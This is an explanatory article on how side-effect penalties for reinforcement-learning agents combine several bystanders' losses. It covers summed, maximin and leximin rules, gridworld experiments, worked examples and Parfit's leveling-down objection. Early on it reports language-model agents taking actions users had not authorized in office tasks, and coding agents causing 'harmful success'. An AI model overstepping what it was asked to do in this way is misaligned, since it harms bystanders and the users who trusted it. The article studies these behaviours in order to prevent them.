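# Maximin and leximin side-effect penalties: attention to the worst-off bystander and the leveling-down objection

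## How a side-effect penalty combines the losses of several people

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an AI agent learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A side-effect penalty is an amount the designer subtracts from that reward when the agent, while doing its task, leaves other people worse off. If the agent's actions affect only one outsider, the penalty can track that person's loss. If several people stand to lose, the designer needs a rule for combining their losses. The obvious rule is to add them up. Maximin, a rule with roots in political philosophy, counts only the largest single loss. Leximin does the same, but when the largest losses under two options are equal, it compares the next-largest. An agent with the same options can behave quite differently under different rules.

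### Why designers penalize side effects

A reward function has to cover both what the agent should do and what it should not do along the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* that an agent carrying a box across a room should not break the vase in its path, and an agent removing a computer virus should not delete unrelated files. A designer can patch the reward after each accident, but this is tedious and does nothing about side effects nobody foresaw. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that goes out for coffee and kills everyone in the shop who stands between it and the purchase, which the reward for fetching coffee does not penalize.

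*Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) starts from a remark by the AI safety researcher Dario Amodei and his co-authors that side effects matter as a proxy for harm to others, so a side effect that everyone likes need not be avoided. On this view, the penalty should apply to harm to people or other agents, and changes to objects such as furniture matter only through how they affect those agents.

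The problem is no longer limited to toy examples. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) reports a test of 11 language models on 201 office tasks with email, calendars and support tickets. The models met the user's goal in 89.2% of runs, but in 15.2% of runs they took at least one action that the user had not authorized, such as commenting on an internal ticket when asked only to answer a customer. In 7.6% of runs, such an action was visible to people outside the workspace. These figures count unauthorized actions regardless of their consequences, and many of the actions followed ambiguous requests. On unambiguous tasks, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorized action. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test for coding agents, uses the term "harmful success" for a finished task with unintended damage, which is worrying because a user who sees the task done may not look for the damage.

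A bystander is a person or other agent whom the AI agent's actions affect but whom it is not working for on this task. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant in gridworlds, which are small simulated boards on which agents move from square to square. The assistant learned to increase one user's empowerment, meaning roughly how much that user's own actions shape what happens next. They compared the bystander's empowerment with what it would have been alongside a reference assistant, for instance one that acts at random. The bystander lost empowerment in 27% to 96% of the generated layouts, depending on what the assistant could do and what it was trying to maximize. Yang and colleagues designed the boards to bring the effect out, so the range is evidence of how easily the effect arises but little evidence of how often it occurs in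 offices or homes. The assistant had no goal of harming anyone, but its objective did not include the bystander's losses.

### The general formula

The remedy is to put them there. In Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, the agent's overall utility is U = u − μR, where u stands for success at the task, R for the size of the agent's impact on the world, and μ for the importance of low impact relative to the task. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the same form at each time step of a learning agent. In words:

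total reward = task reward − penalty weight × penalty

The penalty weight β sets how much task reward is needed to justify a given amount of harm. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate it with a vase and an omelette. Walking around the vase takes the agent a second or two, so even a modest weight makes the detour worthwhile. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and its reward should outweigh the penalty for breaking them. A hard constraint against irreversible changes would forbid the omelette however high its reward. If the task reward is too large, though, an agent might accept a huge penalty to get it, so Armstrong and Levinstein put an upper bound on the task reward u and none on the penalty R.

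A penalty for harm needs a baseline, the state from which a bystander's loss is measured. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues use the simplest one, the initial state. This causes problems in a world that changes by itself, as Krakovna and colleagues showed with a toy sushi restaurant, in which a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With the initial state as baseline, the eaten sushi counts as damage, so the agent takes the dish off the belt before the customer can get it. Using the state that would result if the agent did nothing avoids this problem but creates another. An agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt collects the reward and then puts the vase back, because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing.

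In 2018 Krakovna and colleagues compared each step with what would have happened had the agent skipped only its latest action. By 2020 they had gone back to a baseline that runs from the start of the task, because of cases like an agent that opens a door to leave the house when the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. Once the door is open, the step-by-step comparison treats the broken vase as the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door. The rules for combining losses work with any of these baselines, but the choice of baseline can change who counts as having lost anything.

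### Losses and levels

Write bᵢ for how well off bystander i is at the baseline, and vᵢ for how well off the same person is once the agent has acted. The loss is

Lᵢ = max(bᵢ − vᵢ, 0)

A bystander who ends up at or above the baseline has a loss of zero, so one person's gain never cancels another person's loss. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues get the same effect by rewarding the agent for the smaller of vᵢ and bᵢ, which equals bᵢ minus the loss.

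The number vᵢ by itself is the bystander's level, meaning how well off the person is regardless of the baseline. The person who loses the most may not be the person with the lowest level. Yang and colleagues mention an AI scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager, which leaves everyone else on the team worse off. Suppose, with invented figures, that one colleague, Ana, can currently use a room for 10 hours a week and another, Ben, for 2. A morning booking would take 4 hours from Ana and none from Ben, while an afternoon booking would take 1 hour from Ben and none from Ana.

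The morning booking takes 4 hours from Ana, the largest loss, but she still has 6 hours left, while Ben has 2. An assistant that minimizes the largest loss books the afternoon, because the largest loss is then 1 hour instead of 4. An assistant that maximizes the lowest level books the morning, because that leaves Ben with 2 hours instead of 1. "Protect the worst-off bystander" could mean either rule. Side-effect penalties are based on losses, and so are the cases that follow, except where a case uses levels.

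### The summed, maximin and leximin rules

The summed penalty is the total of all bystanders' losses:

P = L₁ + L₂ + … + Lₙ

The formula above closely follows existing penalties. Krakovna and colleagues describe a family of penalties as a weighted sum, over sources of value, of how far each has moved from the baseline. Replacing the sources of value with bystanders, weighting them equally, and counting only decreases gives this formula. Some designers average instead of adding, as in *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025), where the penalty is the average of the negative changes that an action causes. With a fixed number of bystanders n, averaging ranks actions the same way as adding if the penalty weight is multiplied by n.

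The maximin penalty is the largest single loss:

P = max(L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ)

Maximin is short for maximizing the minimum. Chen and Hooker (2022), in *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization*, write the rule as W(u) = min uᵢ, where W measures how good an outcome is for society and uᵢ is person i's utility, meaning their gain or loss from the decision. If a bystander's utility is their loss with a minus sign, maximizing the minimum utility is the same as minimizing the maximum loss. The rule is therefore often called minimax when it is stated for losses.

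Leximin sorts each option's losses from largest to smallest and compares the lists entry by entry. The option with the smaller loss at the first difference is better. Chen and Hooker give the equivalent procedure for utilities, which is to maximize the smallest utility, then maximize the second smallest without reducing the smallest, and so on. Leximin ranks options but does not assign them a penalty amount, so unlike the other two rules, it does not fit directly into the general formula.

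In another example with invented figures, the scheduling assistant chooses between two plans that affect three colleagues. Plan A causes losses of (4, 1, 0), and plan B causes losses of (3, 3, 3).

| Rule | Plan A: (4, 1, 0) | Plan B: (3, 3, 3) | Better plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed | 5 | 9 | A |
| Maximin | 4 | 3 | B |
| Leximin | largest loss 4 | largest loss 3 | B |

Leximin settles the matter at the first entry, 4 against 3, and never reaches the others.

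The table assumes that both plans do the manager's task equally well. If they do not, the agent's choice also depends on the penalty weight β. The summed penalty is 4 units lower for plan A, so the agent switches to plan B only if B earns more than 4β of extra task reward. The maximin penalty is 1 unit lower for plan B, so the agent switches to plan A if A earns more than β extra. In this example, a smaller difference in task reward is therefore enough to change the agent's choice under maximin.

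### Where maximin comes from, and why a designer might want it

Maximin as a standard of fairness comes from the American political philosopher John Rawls, who published *A Theory of Justice* in 1971. Chen and Hooker summarize his difference principle as allowing inequality only as far as it is necessary to improve the lot of the worst-off. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls*, the theory is about societal practices and institutions, and other principles in it constrain the difference principle.

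The economist Amartya Sen, among others, brought the principle into welfare economics, the field that ranks social outcomes by how well off they leave people. There it became a general rule for comparing distributions of welfare, and Sen derived its lexicographic version, leximin, from a set of axioms. Such a rule can apply to any decision that affects how welfare is distributed, including an agent's choice of which room to book. The principle reached reinforcement learning in this form. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues cite Sen for the "Rawlsian" reward they give their agent, which depends on the expected return of whichever other agent would be worst off. Rawls and Sen were concerned with the person who has the least, whereas a maximin side-effect penalty depends on the person who loses the most.

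"Maximin" is also the name of a rule for choice under uncertainty, which picks the option whose worst possible result is least bad. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called this rule and the fairness criterion "two very different things" and argued for the fairness criterion without relying on the rule. *Be Considerate* contains both, in formulas that look nearly alike. One reward deals with the agent's uncertainty by taking the minimum over the value functions it considers possible, which may help it avoid rare disasters. The other deals with how harm is divided between individuals by taking the minimum over the agents who share the environment.

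Designers have reason to care about that division because a summed penalty can favor concentrating harm on one person. If the scheduling assistant can choose between plan B, with losses of (3, 3, 3), and plan C, with losses of (8, 0, 0), the totals are 9 and 8. An agent with a summed penalty therefore chooses plan C, and one colleague bears all the harm. If taking her hours adds the least to the total this week, it may well do so next week too, and the total doesn't show whose hours were taken. A maximin penalty compares the largest individual losses, 3 and 8, so the agent chooses plan B. Yang and colleagues note that bystanders never consented to any of this. A person who bears all the harm for someone else's convenience has a complaint that three people with a small share each do not have, and maximin is the simplest rule that gives that complaint priority.

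### Strong and weak Pareto

Economists check rules like these against two conditions named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto. Strong Pareto requires that an outcome count as better if it is better for someone and worse for no one. Weak Pareto requires this only if the outcome is better for everyone.

If losses change from (4, 1, 0) to (4, 0, 0), the second colleague gains and nobody is worse off, so the new outcome is better under strong Pareto. Weak Pareto doesn't rank the two outcomes, because the first and third colleagues are no better off. A change from (4, 2, 1) to (3, 1, 0) helps all three, so the new outcome is better under both conditions. Strong Pareto is harder for a rule to meet because it requires a ranking in more cases. Any rule that meets it also meets weak Pareto, because a change that helps everyone also helps someone and hurts no one.

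Like "worst-off", "better for someone" can refer to levels or to losses. If only Ana's room time changes, from 10 hours to 12, strong Pareto applied to levels counts the change as an improvement. If her baseline is 10 hours, her loss is zero in both outcomes, so they are equal in terms of losses.

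## A gridworld agent that leaves a toy for six other users

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues used small gridworld boards to test several rules for weighing other people's interests. Some rules depend on how well off people end up, and one depends on how much they lose. Their paper, *Be Considerate*, came out as a preprint in 2021 and as a conference paper in 2022, and only the preprint includes the formula closest to maximin between people. On one board, six other agents all want to play with the same doll, and the learning agent leaves it in a different place under each rule.

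### One agent acts, then the others

In the basic setup, only one agent learns. It acts until it reaches a terminal state, which ends its run, and only then do the others start. They follow fixed policies, so the agent can't bargain with them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues chose this arrangement because in many real settings an AI agent can't make people cooperate. They compare it to a kitchen that university students share, where each cook has to work with whatever the last one left behind. They concede that people and agents don't generally act in turns like this, though a household robot that works while the residents are out comes close.

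The agent needs some idea of what the others want. A value function V gives, for each state of the board, the total reward that someone can expect from then on. The agent works with a set of possible value functions and a probability P(V) for each. The set may contain one function per bystander, or several guesses about a single bystander. The agent then receives:

before the last step: α₁ × r₁

at the last step: α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × F

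Here r₁ is the agent's own task reward, and F measures how good the final state is for those who come next. The discount factor γ can make later rewards count for less, but it equals 1 in all the experiments. α₁ and α₂ are the "caring coefficients". An agent with α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 pursues only its own task, while an agent with α₁ = 0 ignores its own task reward. Raising α₂ has much the same effect as raising the penalty weight β.

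There are three versions of F, where s₀ is the initial state and s′ the final one:

| Auxiliary reward | F |
|---|---|
| Expected return | Σ P(V) × V(s′) |
| Worst case | the smallest V(s′) among all V with P(V) > 0 |
| Negative change | Σ P(V) × min(V(s′), V(s₀)) |

The expected-return and worst-case rewards depend on levels, so the agent can earn more by helping bystanders as well as by not harming them. The negative-change reward depends on losses, but it still allows some harm, because the agent can set a bystander back in one way and then do just enough good to bring them up to the baseline.

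Because F comes only at the end and is often negative, the agent may also have a reason never to finish. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues prove that this can't happen with the expected-return reward if there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and some policy is certain to finish. An agent that never finishes then accumulates an infinitely negative reward, which is worse than any finite penalty at the end. Outside those conditions the problem can remain, and they list it as a limitation.

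### Kitchens and keys

The first experiments have a single bystander, so they show the effect of considering others without raising the question of how to divide harm between people. In four kitchen tasks, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues gave the agent the expected-return reward with both coefficients at 1 and counted the extra steps that it and the next cook needed. In three of the tasks, an agent with only its task reward left the fridge open, the kitchen contaminated with peanut, or the salt off the shelf, and the next cook couldn't finish. The considerate agent prevented all three failures by taking one or two extra steps. In the fourth task, it switched on an oven it didn't need, which saved the next cook two steps.

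They also trained an agent in the style of Krakovna and colleagues, which considers only what it could do itself in the future. It cleaned up the peanut in one step, which would have been enough for a cook without allergies, but the next cook had an allergy and needed a two-step disinfection. The agent was also tall and put the salt on the top shelf, where a shorter cook needed an extra step to reach it. So it matters whose abilities the agent considers, even before we decide how to combine several people's interests.

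A larger board, Craft-World, has a factory that agents can enter only with the board's single key. The researchers varied α₂ from 0 to 7. At 0 the agent leaves with the key and the next agent can't make its box. Slightly above 0 it returns the key. At higher values it brings extra materials to the factory for the next agent, but loses more reward than the next agent gains, so the average reward of the two falls.

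The preprint gives exact figures for a variant where both agents act at the same time. An agent that keeps the key gets −24 and the other agent gets −123. If the agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and the other agent gains 90, so returning it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1/90. Letting the other agent use the key first lowers the agent's score by 8 points and raises the other's by 8, so it becomes worthwhile once α₂ exceeds 1. With one bystander, α₂ is therefore the most points the agent will give up for each point the bystander gains.

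### Where the agent leaves the doll

The doll board has six agents, each with its own entry point. An agent enters, plays with the doll, leaves it somewhere for the next agent, and exits where it entered, losing 1 point per step. Only agent 1 learns, with caring coefficients of 1 for itself and 10 for the others. It treats the six agents' value functions as equally likely. The six include agent 1 itself, in case it returns, so only five are strictly bystanders.

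Under each reward the best policy is different:

- With the expected-return reward, the agent leaves the doll as close as possible to the majority of the agents.
- With the worst-case reward, it leaves the doll where the distance to the farthest agent is smallest.
- With the negative-change reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would make things worse for agent 6.
- In the style of Krakovna and colleagues, it leaves the doll at its own entry point.
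- With no extra reward, it walks off with the doll.

On this board each value function belongs to a different agent, so the lowest value is the worst-off agent's. The worst-case reward therefore amounts to maximin between people, applied to levels of value.

The result appears only as a figure of a single board with an arrow for each rule, without coordinates, distances or scores. A workshop version, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others* by Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, reports the same placements with a coefficient of 5 instead of 10, which suggests that the placements don't depend on the exact weight. But one board can't show how often the rules disagree, and without distances readers can't tell how much the others give up for the farthest agent.

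In an invented example, six users are on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 20, and the agent can leave a toy anywhere on the line. The shorter a user's walk to the toy, the better that user's level. For now, the example ignores the agent's own effort.

| Toy left at | Walks of the six users | Total | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2, 1, 0, 1, 2, 18 | 24 | 18 |
| 10 | 10, 9, 8, 7, 6, 10 | 50 | 10 |

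An agent that minimizes the total distance leaves the toy at 2, though anywhere between 2 and 3 gives the same total of 24. A maximin agent leaves it at 10, halfway between the outermost users. Compared with position 2, the user at 20 walks 8 fewer steps, and the other five together walk 34 more.

The four users at 1, 2, 3 and 4 don't affect the maximin choice. They could stand anywhere between 0 and 20, and the agent would still leave the toy at 10. It would do the same if a hundred more users arrived at position 2, though each of them would then have to walk 8 steps instead of none. The agent's penalty also wouldn't rise if it lengthened the middle users' walks to any distance up to 10, which makes leveling down possible. The summed choice can also be unaffected by a change in a user's position. If the user at 20 moved to 200, the agent would still leave the toy at 2.

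The same caring coefficient weights users differently under the two rules. Suppose α₁ is 1 and α₂ is 10, as on the doll board, and the agent loses 1 point per step. With the expected-return reward, each user has a probability of 1/6, so saving any one user a step is worth 10/6, or about 1.7 steps of the agent's own effort. With the worst-case reward, saving the farthest user a step is worth 10 steps of effort, six times as much, and saving anyone else a step is worth nothing.

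If the toy starts anywhere between 0 and 20, any move lengthens somebody's walk, so an agent with the negative-change reward leaves it alone. A maximin penalty on losses has the same effect, because the largest loss is zero if the toy stays put. This keeps every user's walk as it was, even if it was long. If the toy starts at 19, it stays there, and the six users walk 86 steps in total. The agent's long trip to position 10 comes from applying maximin to levels instead of losses, and a designer who only wants to prevent side effects would not get it.

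### A key that not everyone can reach

Another board in the conference paper concerns access instead of distance, and it makes the neglect of people in the middle easier to see. Five bystanders, A to E, may each want to collect a package from a locked mail room. The agent must leave the only key in one of three places. Two bystanders can get into Room 1, four into Room 2, and all five into the Common Area, which is the farthest away. The agent's extra reward is α₂ times the share of bystanders who can still collect their package.

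With α₂ at 1, the agent left the key in Room 1, the nearest place. At 5 it chose Room 2, which shut out only E, and at 25 it chose the Common Area. Including E adds a fifth of the bystanders, so it is worth one step of effort at a coefficient of 5 and five steps at 25. Under an averaging rule, E gets access only when the coefficient for all bystanders is so large that a fifth of it outweighs the effort of the extra walk.

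Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues did not run this board with a worst-off rule, but we can work out the result. The rule scores each place by the person it serves worst, with 1 for access and 0 for none, so the Common Area scores 1 and both rooms score 0. At a coefficient of 5, E's access alone is worth five steps, so the agent is more willing to make the trip for E's sake. But if the Common Area were closed, Room 1 and Room 2 would tie at 0, and the agent would leave the key in Room 1 because it is nearer. Three people would then go without their packages, whereas only one would if the key were in Room 2.

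### A separate reward for the worst-off agent

In the preprint, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also write out the separate reward for whichever agent would be worst off. It first works out each agent's expected value, and only then takes the minimum over agents. At the last step the learning agent receives:

α₁ × r₁ + γ × minᵢ (αᵢ × E[Vᵢ(s′)])

E[Vᵢ(s′)] is the average of agent i's possible values in the final state, weighted by their probabilities, and αᵢ is the caring coefficient for agent i.

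In an invented example, Ana's value will be −10 for certain, while Ben's will be −2 with probability 0.9 and −30 with probability 0.1. The worst-case reward depends on Ben's possible −30, so the agent attends to Ben. Ben's expected value is −4.8, which is better than Ana's −10, so with equal coefficients in the new formula the agent attends to Ana.

Neither paper tests the formula, so how well it works is unknown. The preprint's experiments use the other rewards, and the conference paper keeps only a sentence suggesting that one could consider the expected return of whoever would be worst off. The preprint says its method makes it possible to address fairness, but acknowledges not exploring this "in great measure".

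The formula also has a flaw. Because the caring coefficients are inside the minimum, raising a person's coefficient can make the agent ignore them. If two people have values of 4 and 6 and both coefficients are 1, the minimum is 4, so the agent attends to the first person. If a designer doubles that person's coefficient to make the agent care more about them, the products become 8 and 6, and the agent attends to the second person instead. A coefficient of zero is worse. As long as all values are positive, it makes the minimum 0 whatever happens to the other person, so the agent cares about neither.

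The coefficients work as intended when the values are negative. If the values are −4 and −6, the agent attends to the second person. Doubling the first person's coefficient gives −8 and −6, so the agent attends to the first person instead. On the boards in *Be Considerate* where agents collect rewards, agents lose a point at every step and the values are negative, so a test there would probably have missed the problem. A designer can avoid it by using losses, which are never negative, and minimizing the largest product of coefficient and loss. With losses of 4 and 6, doubling the first coefficient also shifts the agent's attention to the first person.

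A related difficulty, which Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues note, is that different agents may earn rewards on very different scales, and it is hard to say what coefficients would correct for this. The problem affects sums too, but it can make a rule for the worst-off fail completely. If one person's costs are measured in hundreds and everyone else's in ones, that person will look worst off nearly all the time, and the agent will serve them alone. The formula takes the minimum over all agents, including the learning agent, so the learning agent itself could be the one who looks worst off.

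### The garden and the fence

An experiment tested caring coefficients for individual people, though with a sum instead of a minimum. Three agents want to reach an exit, and they lose 1 point per step. Agent 2 has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through it. Agent 1 is the learning agent, and it gives itself and agent 3 a coefficient of 1 each.

The agent walked straight through the garden when its coefficient for agent 2 was 0. At 1, it took the longer way round. At 10, it built a fence, even though it lost 50 points by doing so, and the fence forced agent 3 to take the longer way as well.

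A fence that keeps out one trespasser saves agent 2 a loss of 20. At a coefficient of 1, that is worth 20 points to the learning agent, less than the 50 it loses by building the fence. At a coefficient of 10, it is worth 200, which more than makes up for the 50. Agent 3's extra steps still enter the sum at 1 point each, but they hardly matter next to 200. A large enough coefficient for one person therefore brings a summed reward close to a rule that considers only that person, and whoever is in the way is made worse off. Under an actual worst-off rule, agent 3's detour would have no weight as long as agent 2 remained the worse off of the two.

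Agent 3 is not badly treated here. A few extra steps are a small burden compared with losing a garden, and most people would probably accept them. But nothing in the weighting keeps that burden small, because the designer fixed the coefficient before anyone knew how long the detour would be.

### Later work

In a workshop paper, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI*, Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) present their earlier results as a step towards pluralistic alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and behavior fit the variety of human values. The shared kitchen now has a robot chef that shouldn't finish the milk if others may need it, and the garden belongs to Alice, whose fence makes Bob take a longer route. The paper contains no new experiment and again describes the worst-off agent only in words.

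It does suggest the generalized Gini rule, which gives larger caring coefficients to people with lower expected returns. Everyone keeps some influence on the agent's choice, and the worst-off have the most. Because the coefficients multiply terms in a sum, a larger coefficient always means more attention, whether the values are positive or negative, so the rule avoids the flaw in the preprint's formula.

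No implementation of the worst-off-agent reward from 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* describes the most similar system, tested on boards based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a vat to save a child trapped inside. On one board, where a rescue required a detour, an agent with only its task reward never saved the trapped person, while the full system did in 99.8% of runs late in training. On a board with an empty vat in the way, the full system almost always left the vat intact.

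Unlike the agents in *Be Considerate*, this agent doesn't need to know other people's rewards. It scores a person's situation by how valuable that position would be to the agent itself, averaged over many randomly generated goals. But the average is over goals, not people, and each board has at most one person to rescue, so the agent never has to decide whose loss matters most.

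## A delivery robot with one unavoidable loss, and the leveling-down objection

In the mail-room example, closing the Common Area left E without a package whatever the agent did. A rule that depends only on the worst-off bystander gave the agent no reason to protect access for the other four. That example used levels, but a maximin penalty on losses has the same fault whenever one bystander suffers a large loss that the agent can't prevent.

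### Two routes to the same door

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a delivery robot must unload a parcel in front of A's garage. A loses 10 minutes whichever route the robot takes. Route 1 affects nobody else. Route 2 is slightly faster, but the robot blocks a narrow lane, so B and C lose 9 minutes each. The penalty weight is 1.

| | Route 1 | Route 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses of A, B and C | (10, 0, 0) | (10, 9, 9) |
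| Task reward | 5 | 5.1 |
| Total reward, maximin penalty | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5.1 − 10 = −4.9 |
| Total reward, summed penalty | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5.1 − 28 = −22.9 |

The robot takes route 2 with the maximin penalty and route 1 with the summed penalty. On route 2, B and C lose 18 minutes between them and the robot earns 0.1 more task reward. The totals are all negative, so the example assumes that the robot has to deliver; if it could turn the job down, it would stay at the depot and score 0. If both task rewards were 10 higher, the robot would deliver by choice and take the same route under each rule as before.

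A designer who sees the robot blocking the lane will probably raise the penalty weight β. Under maximin, the robot still takes route 2 however large β is, because the penalty is 10β on both routes and cancels out of the comparison. With a summed penalty, the robot would take route 2 only if β were below 0.1/18, or about 0.006.

The same holds for any unavoidable loss. If A loses M whatever the agent does, the maximin penalty is

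P = max(M, L₂, …, Lₙ) = M

as long as nobody else loses more than M. Every other loss up to M is free. Only a loss above M counts, and then only the part above M. If B lost 10.1 minutes, the penalty would rise by 0.1, just enough to cancel the extra task reward. The worse the harm to A, the more harm the agent can do to everyone else at no cost.

An agent that learns by trial and error can't discover the problem either, because it receives the same penalty whether it goes through the lane or around it. The only difference in its reward is the extra 0.1 for taking the lane. The robot also wouldn't pull over to let B pass if doing so reduced its task reward at all, even by 0.01.

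It is odd for A's loss to decide whether B and C matter, since A loses 10 minutes either way. If the robot could unload without bothering A on either route, the largest losses would be 0 and 9, and the maximin robot would take route 1. *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* (2018) gives a similar case with levels of well-being instead of losses. Under maximin, the distributions (1, 7, 8) and (1, 3, 5) are equally good, but if the first person gains 10 in both, (11, 7, 8) is better than (11, 3, 5). Maximin violates what economists call separability, the condition that a person who is equally well off under two options shouldn't affect the choice between them. Adding up losses satisfies separability, and so does leximin, which would rank route 1 first.

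The robot's choice also depends on when the designer applies the penalty. In the table, the robot gets one penalty for the whole trip. If it were instead penalized at each step for the largest new loss, blocking the lane would add a penalty of 9 and unloading would add 10. Route 2 would then score −13.9, and the robot would take route 1. But B and C lose their time at the same step, so C's 9 minutes would still add nothing to the penalty.

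### Subtracting the part nobody can avoid

Researchers who train models to serve several groups of people have run into the same difficulty. A common method minimizes the highest average error of any group. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations* that one group's data may be so hard to predict that even the best possible model makes large errors on it. That group can then dominate the training, regardless of how the model performs on the others. *Minimax Regret Estimation for Generalizing Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Multisite Data* (2024) describes this problem in studies that combine results from several sites, where a few noisy sites can skew the whole estimate toward their own results.

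The remedy of Mo and colleagues is to subtract from each group's error the lowest error that any available model could achieve for that group. They call the difference regret, and they minimize the largest regret instead of the largest error. A designer can do the same with bystanders:

regret of bystander i = Lᵢ − (the smallest loss i could have under any option)

A's smallest possible loss is 10, while B and C could lose nothing. The regrets are therefore (0, 0, 0) on route 1 and (0, 9, 9) on route 2. With a maximin penalty on regret, route 1 scores 5 and route 2 scores −3.9, so the robot takes route 1.

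This works only if A's loss is the same under every option the designer counts. Suppose the robot could also take a third route and unload behind the building, which spares A but delays another bystander, D, by 30 minutes. A's smallest possible loss is now 0, so A's regret is 10 on both original routes, and the largest regret on each is also 10. The robot goes back to blocking the lane for 0.1 of reward, because the third route is available even though the robot won't take it. Staying at the depot would have the same effect if it counted as an option, so the designer has to calculate the smallest losses from completed deliveries only. Regret also needs a separate calculation for each bystander, which is easy with two routes but hard for an agent with millions of possible plans.

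Ties of this kind also arise when people make plans. After a disaster, relief teams can visit only some of the affected sites, and they want to hear from every kind of community, such as displaced people and the communities that host them. *A lexicographic maximin approach to the selective assessment routing problem* (Hakimifar, Hemmelmayr and Tricoire, 2022) discusses an earlier method that raises the lowest coverage of any group as far as possible and then chooses the quickest of the tied plans. Coverage is the share of a group's sites that the teams visit. In one illustration, a plan that takes 8.49 units of time has coverage of 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.56, while another takes 8.56 and raises the third figure to 0.56. The earlier method would choose the quicker plan, so the third group would lose coverage to save less than 1% of the time. As with the robot, the worst-off are equally badly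 off under both plans, so a small gain in efficiency decides the choice.

### Parfit's objection

The robot makes B and C worse off without making A better off. Philosophers call this leveling down, and Derek Parfit's 1991 lecture *Equality or Priority?* contains the best-known argument about it. His argument concerns the view that inequality is bad in itself, and not only because it causes envy or conflict or gives some people power over others.

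He separates the two ideas with an imaginary world whose halves don't know of each other's existence. Half of humanity is at level 100 and half at level 200. The alternative is a world with everyone at 145. People are better off on average in the divided world, but someone may still think it worse because of the inequality. The halves have no contact, so this person can't be objecting to envy or domination and must think the inequality itself is bad.

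Parfit then points out that if inequality is bad in itself, its disappearance must be an improvement in one respect, however it comes about. On this view, if a natural disaster brought the better-off down to everyone else's level and nobody gained, the result would be better in one respect. The same would be true if half the people were blind and someone blinded the rest. Many people find this impossible to believe. Parfit does not object to redistribution that helps someone. He imagines a world in which one twin in every pair is born blind, and says he is inclined to accept a policy of transplanting one eye from each sighted newborn to the blind twin, because the blind twins would gain a great deal.

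Egalitarians usually care about welfare as well as equality, so they can reply that they would never recommend blinding anyone. Parfit thinks this reply misses his objection, which is that leveling down is not good in any respect, not even one that other considerations outweigh.

People who want more equality can avoid the objection if they don't regard inequality as bad in itself. They may think, for instance, that someone who is worse off through no fault of their own has a claim to be raised to the level of others, but no claim to have others brought down.

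### Indifferent to leveling down, or in favor of it

Route 2 levels down for the bystanders, but somebody gains from the extra 0.1 in task reward, perhaps a customer who gets the parcel a little sooner. If the task rewards were equal, route 2 would only level down. The maximin penalty would be 10 on both routes, so maximin would be indifferent between them rather than favor leveling down.

That indifference violates strong Pareto, since route 1 is better for B and C and worse for nobody. Maximin still satisfies weak Pareto, because if everyone's loss shrinks, the largest loss shrinks too. It fails strong Pareto because it is an extreme case of the generalized Gini rule, with a weight of 1 on the worst-off person and 0 on everyone else. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the efficiency of Gini rules to their positive weights, and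 maximin has only one positive weight.

Philosophers can define maximin so that it avoids the violation. In *Is Maximin egalitarian?*, Barrett (2018) takes it to mean only that an outcome is more just if its worst-off person is better off, which leaves open how to rank outcomes whose worst-off people are equally well off. A designer can't leave this open, because a penalty has to be a number. Two outcomes with the same largest loss get the same penalty, so the task reward determines which one the robot chooses.

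A penalty that favors leveling down is easy to write by accident. A designer who wants bystanders to share the burden fairly might penalize the spread, meaning the largest loss minus the smallest:

P = max(L₁, …, Lₙ) − min(L₁, …, Lₙ)

The spread is 10 on route 1 and 1 on route 2. With a penalty weight of 1, route 1 scores 5 − 10 = −5 and route 2 scores 5.1 − 1 = 4.1. The robot would now give up as much as 9 points of task reward to take route 2 and block the lane. If it could delay all three people by 12 minutes, the spread would be 0, and it would prefer that to route 1, although everyone, including A, would be worse off. A spread penalty therefore violates weak Pareto as well as strong Pareto.

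Parfit's objection applies to the spread penalty, which treats the 9 minutes that B and C lose as an improvement. It doesn't apply to maximin, which never counts those lost minutes in favor of route 2. But this makes little difference to B and C, because two routes almost never earn exactly the same task reward. In practice, a robot that is indifferent to their losses will cause them nearly every time doing so earns more reward.

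A designer who uses Parfit's objection as a test may choose the worse penalty. Suppose the penalty is the sum of all losses plus the spread. The objection applies to this penalty because it rewards equality for its own sake. But the penalty is 10 + 10 = 20 on route 1 and 28 + 1 = 29 on route 2, so the robot takes route 1, as it would with any weight on the spread below 2. Maximin avoids the objection but sends the robot down the lane. A better test for a designer is whether an extra loss to one bystander, with everything else unchanged, always raises the penalty. The sum of losses alone passes this test. Maximin and the spread alone fail it, as does the combined penalty if the weight on the spread is large enough.

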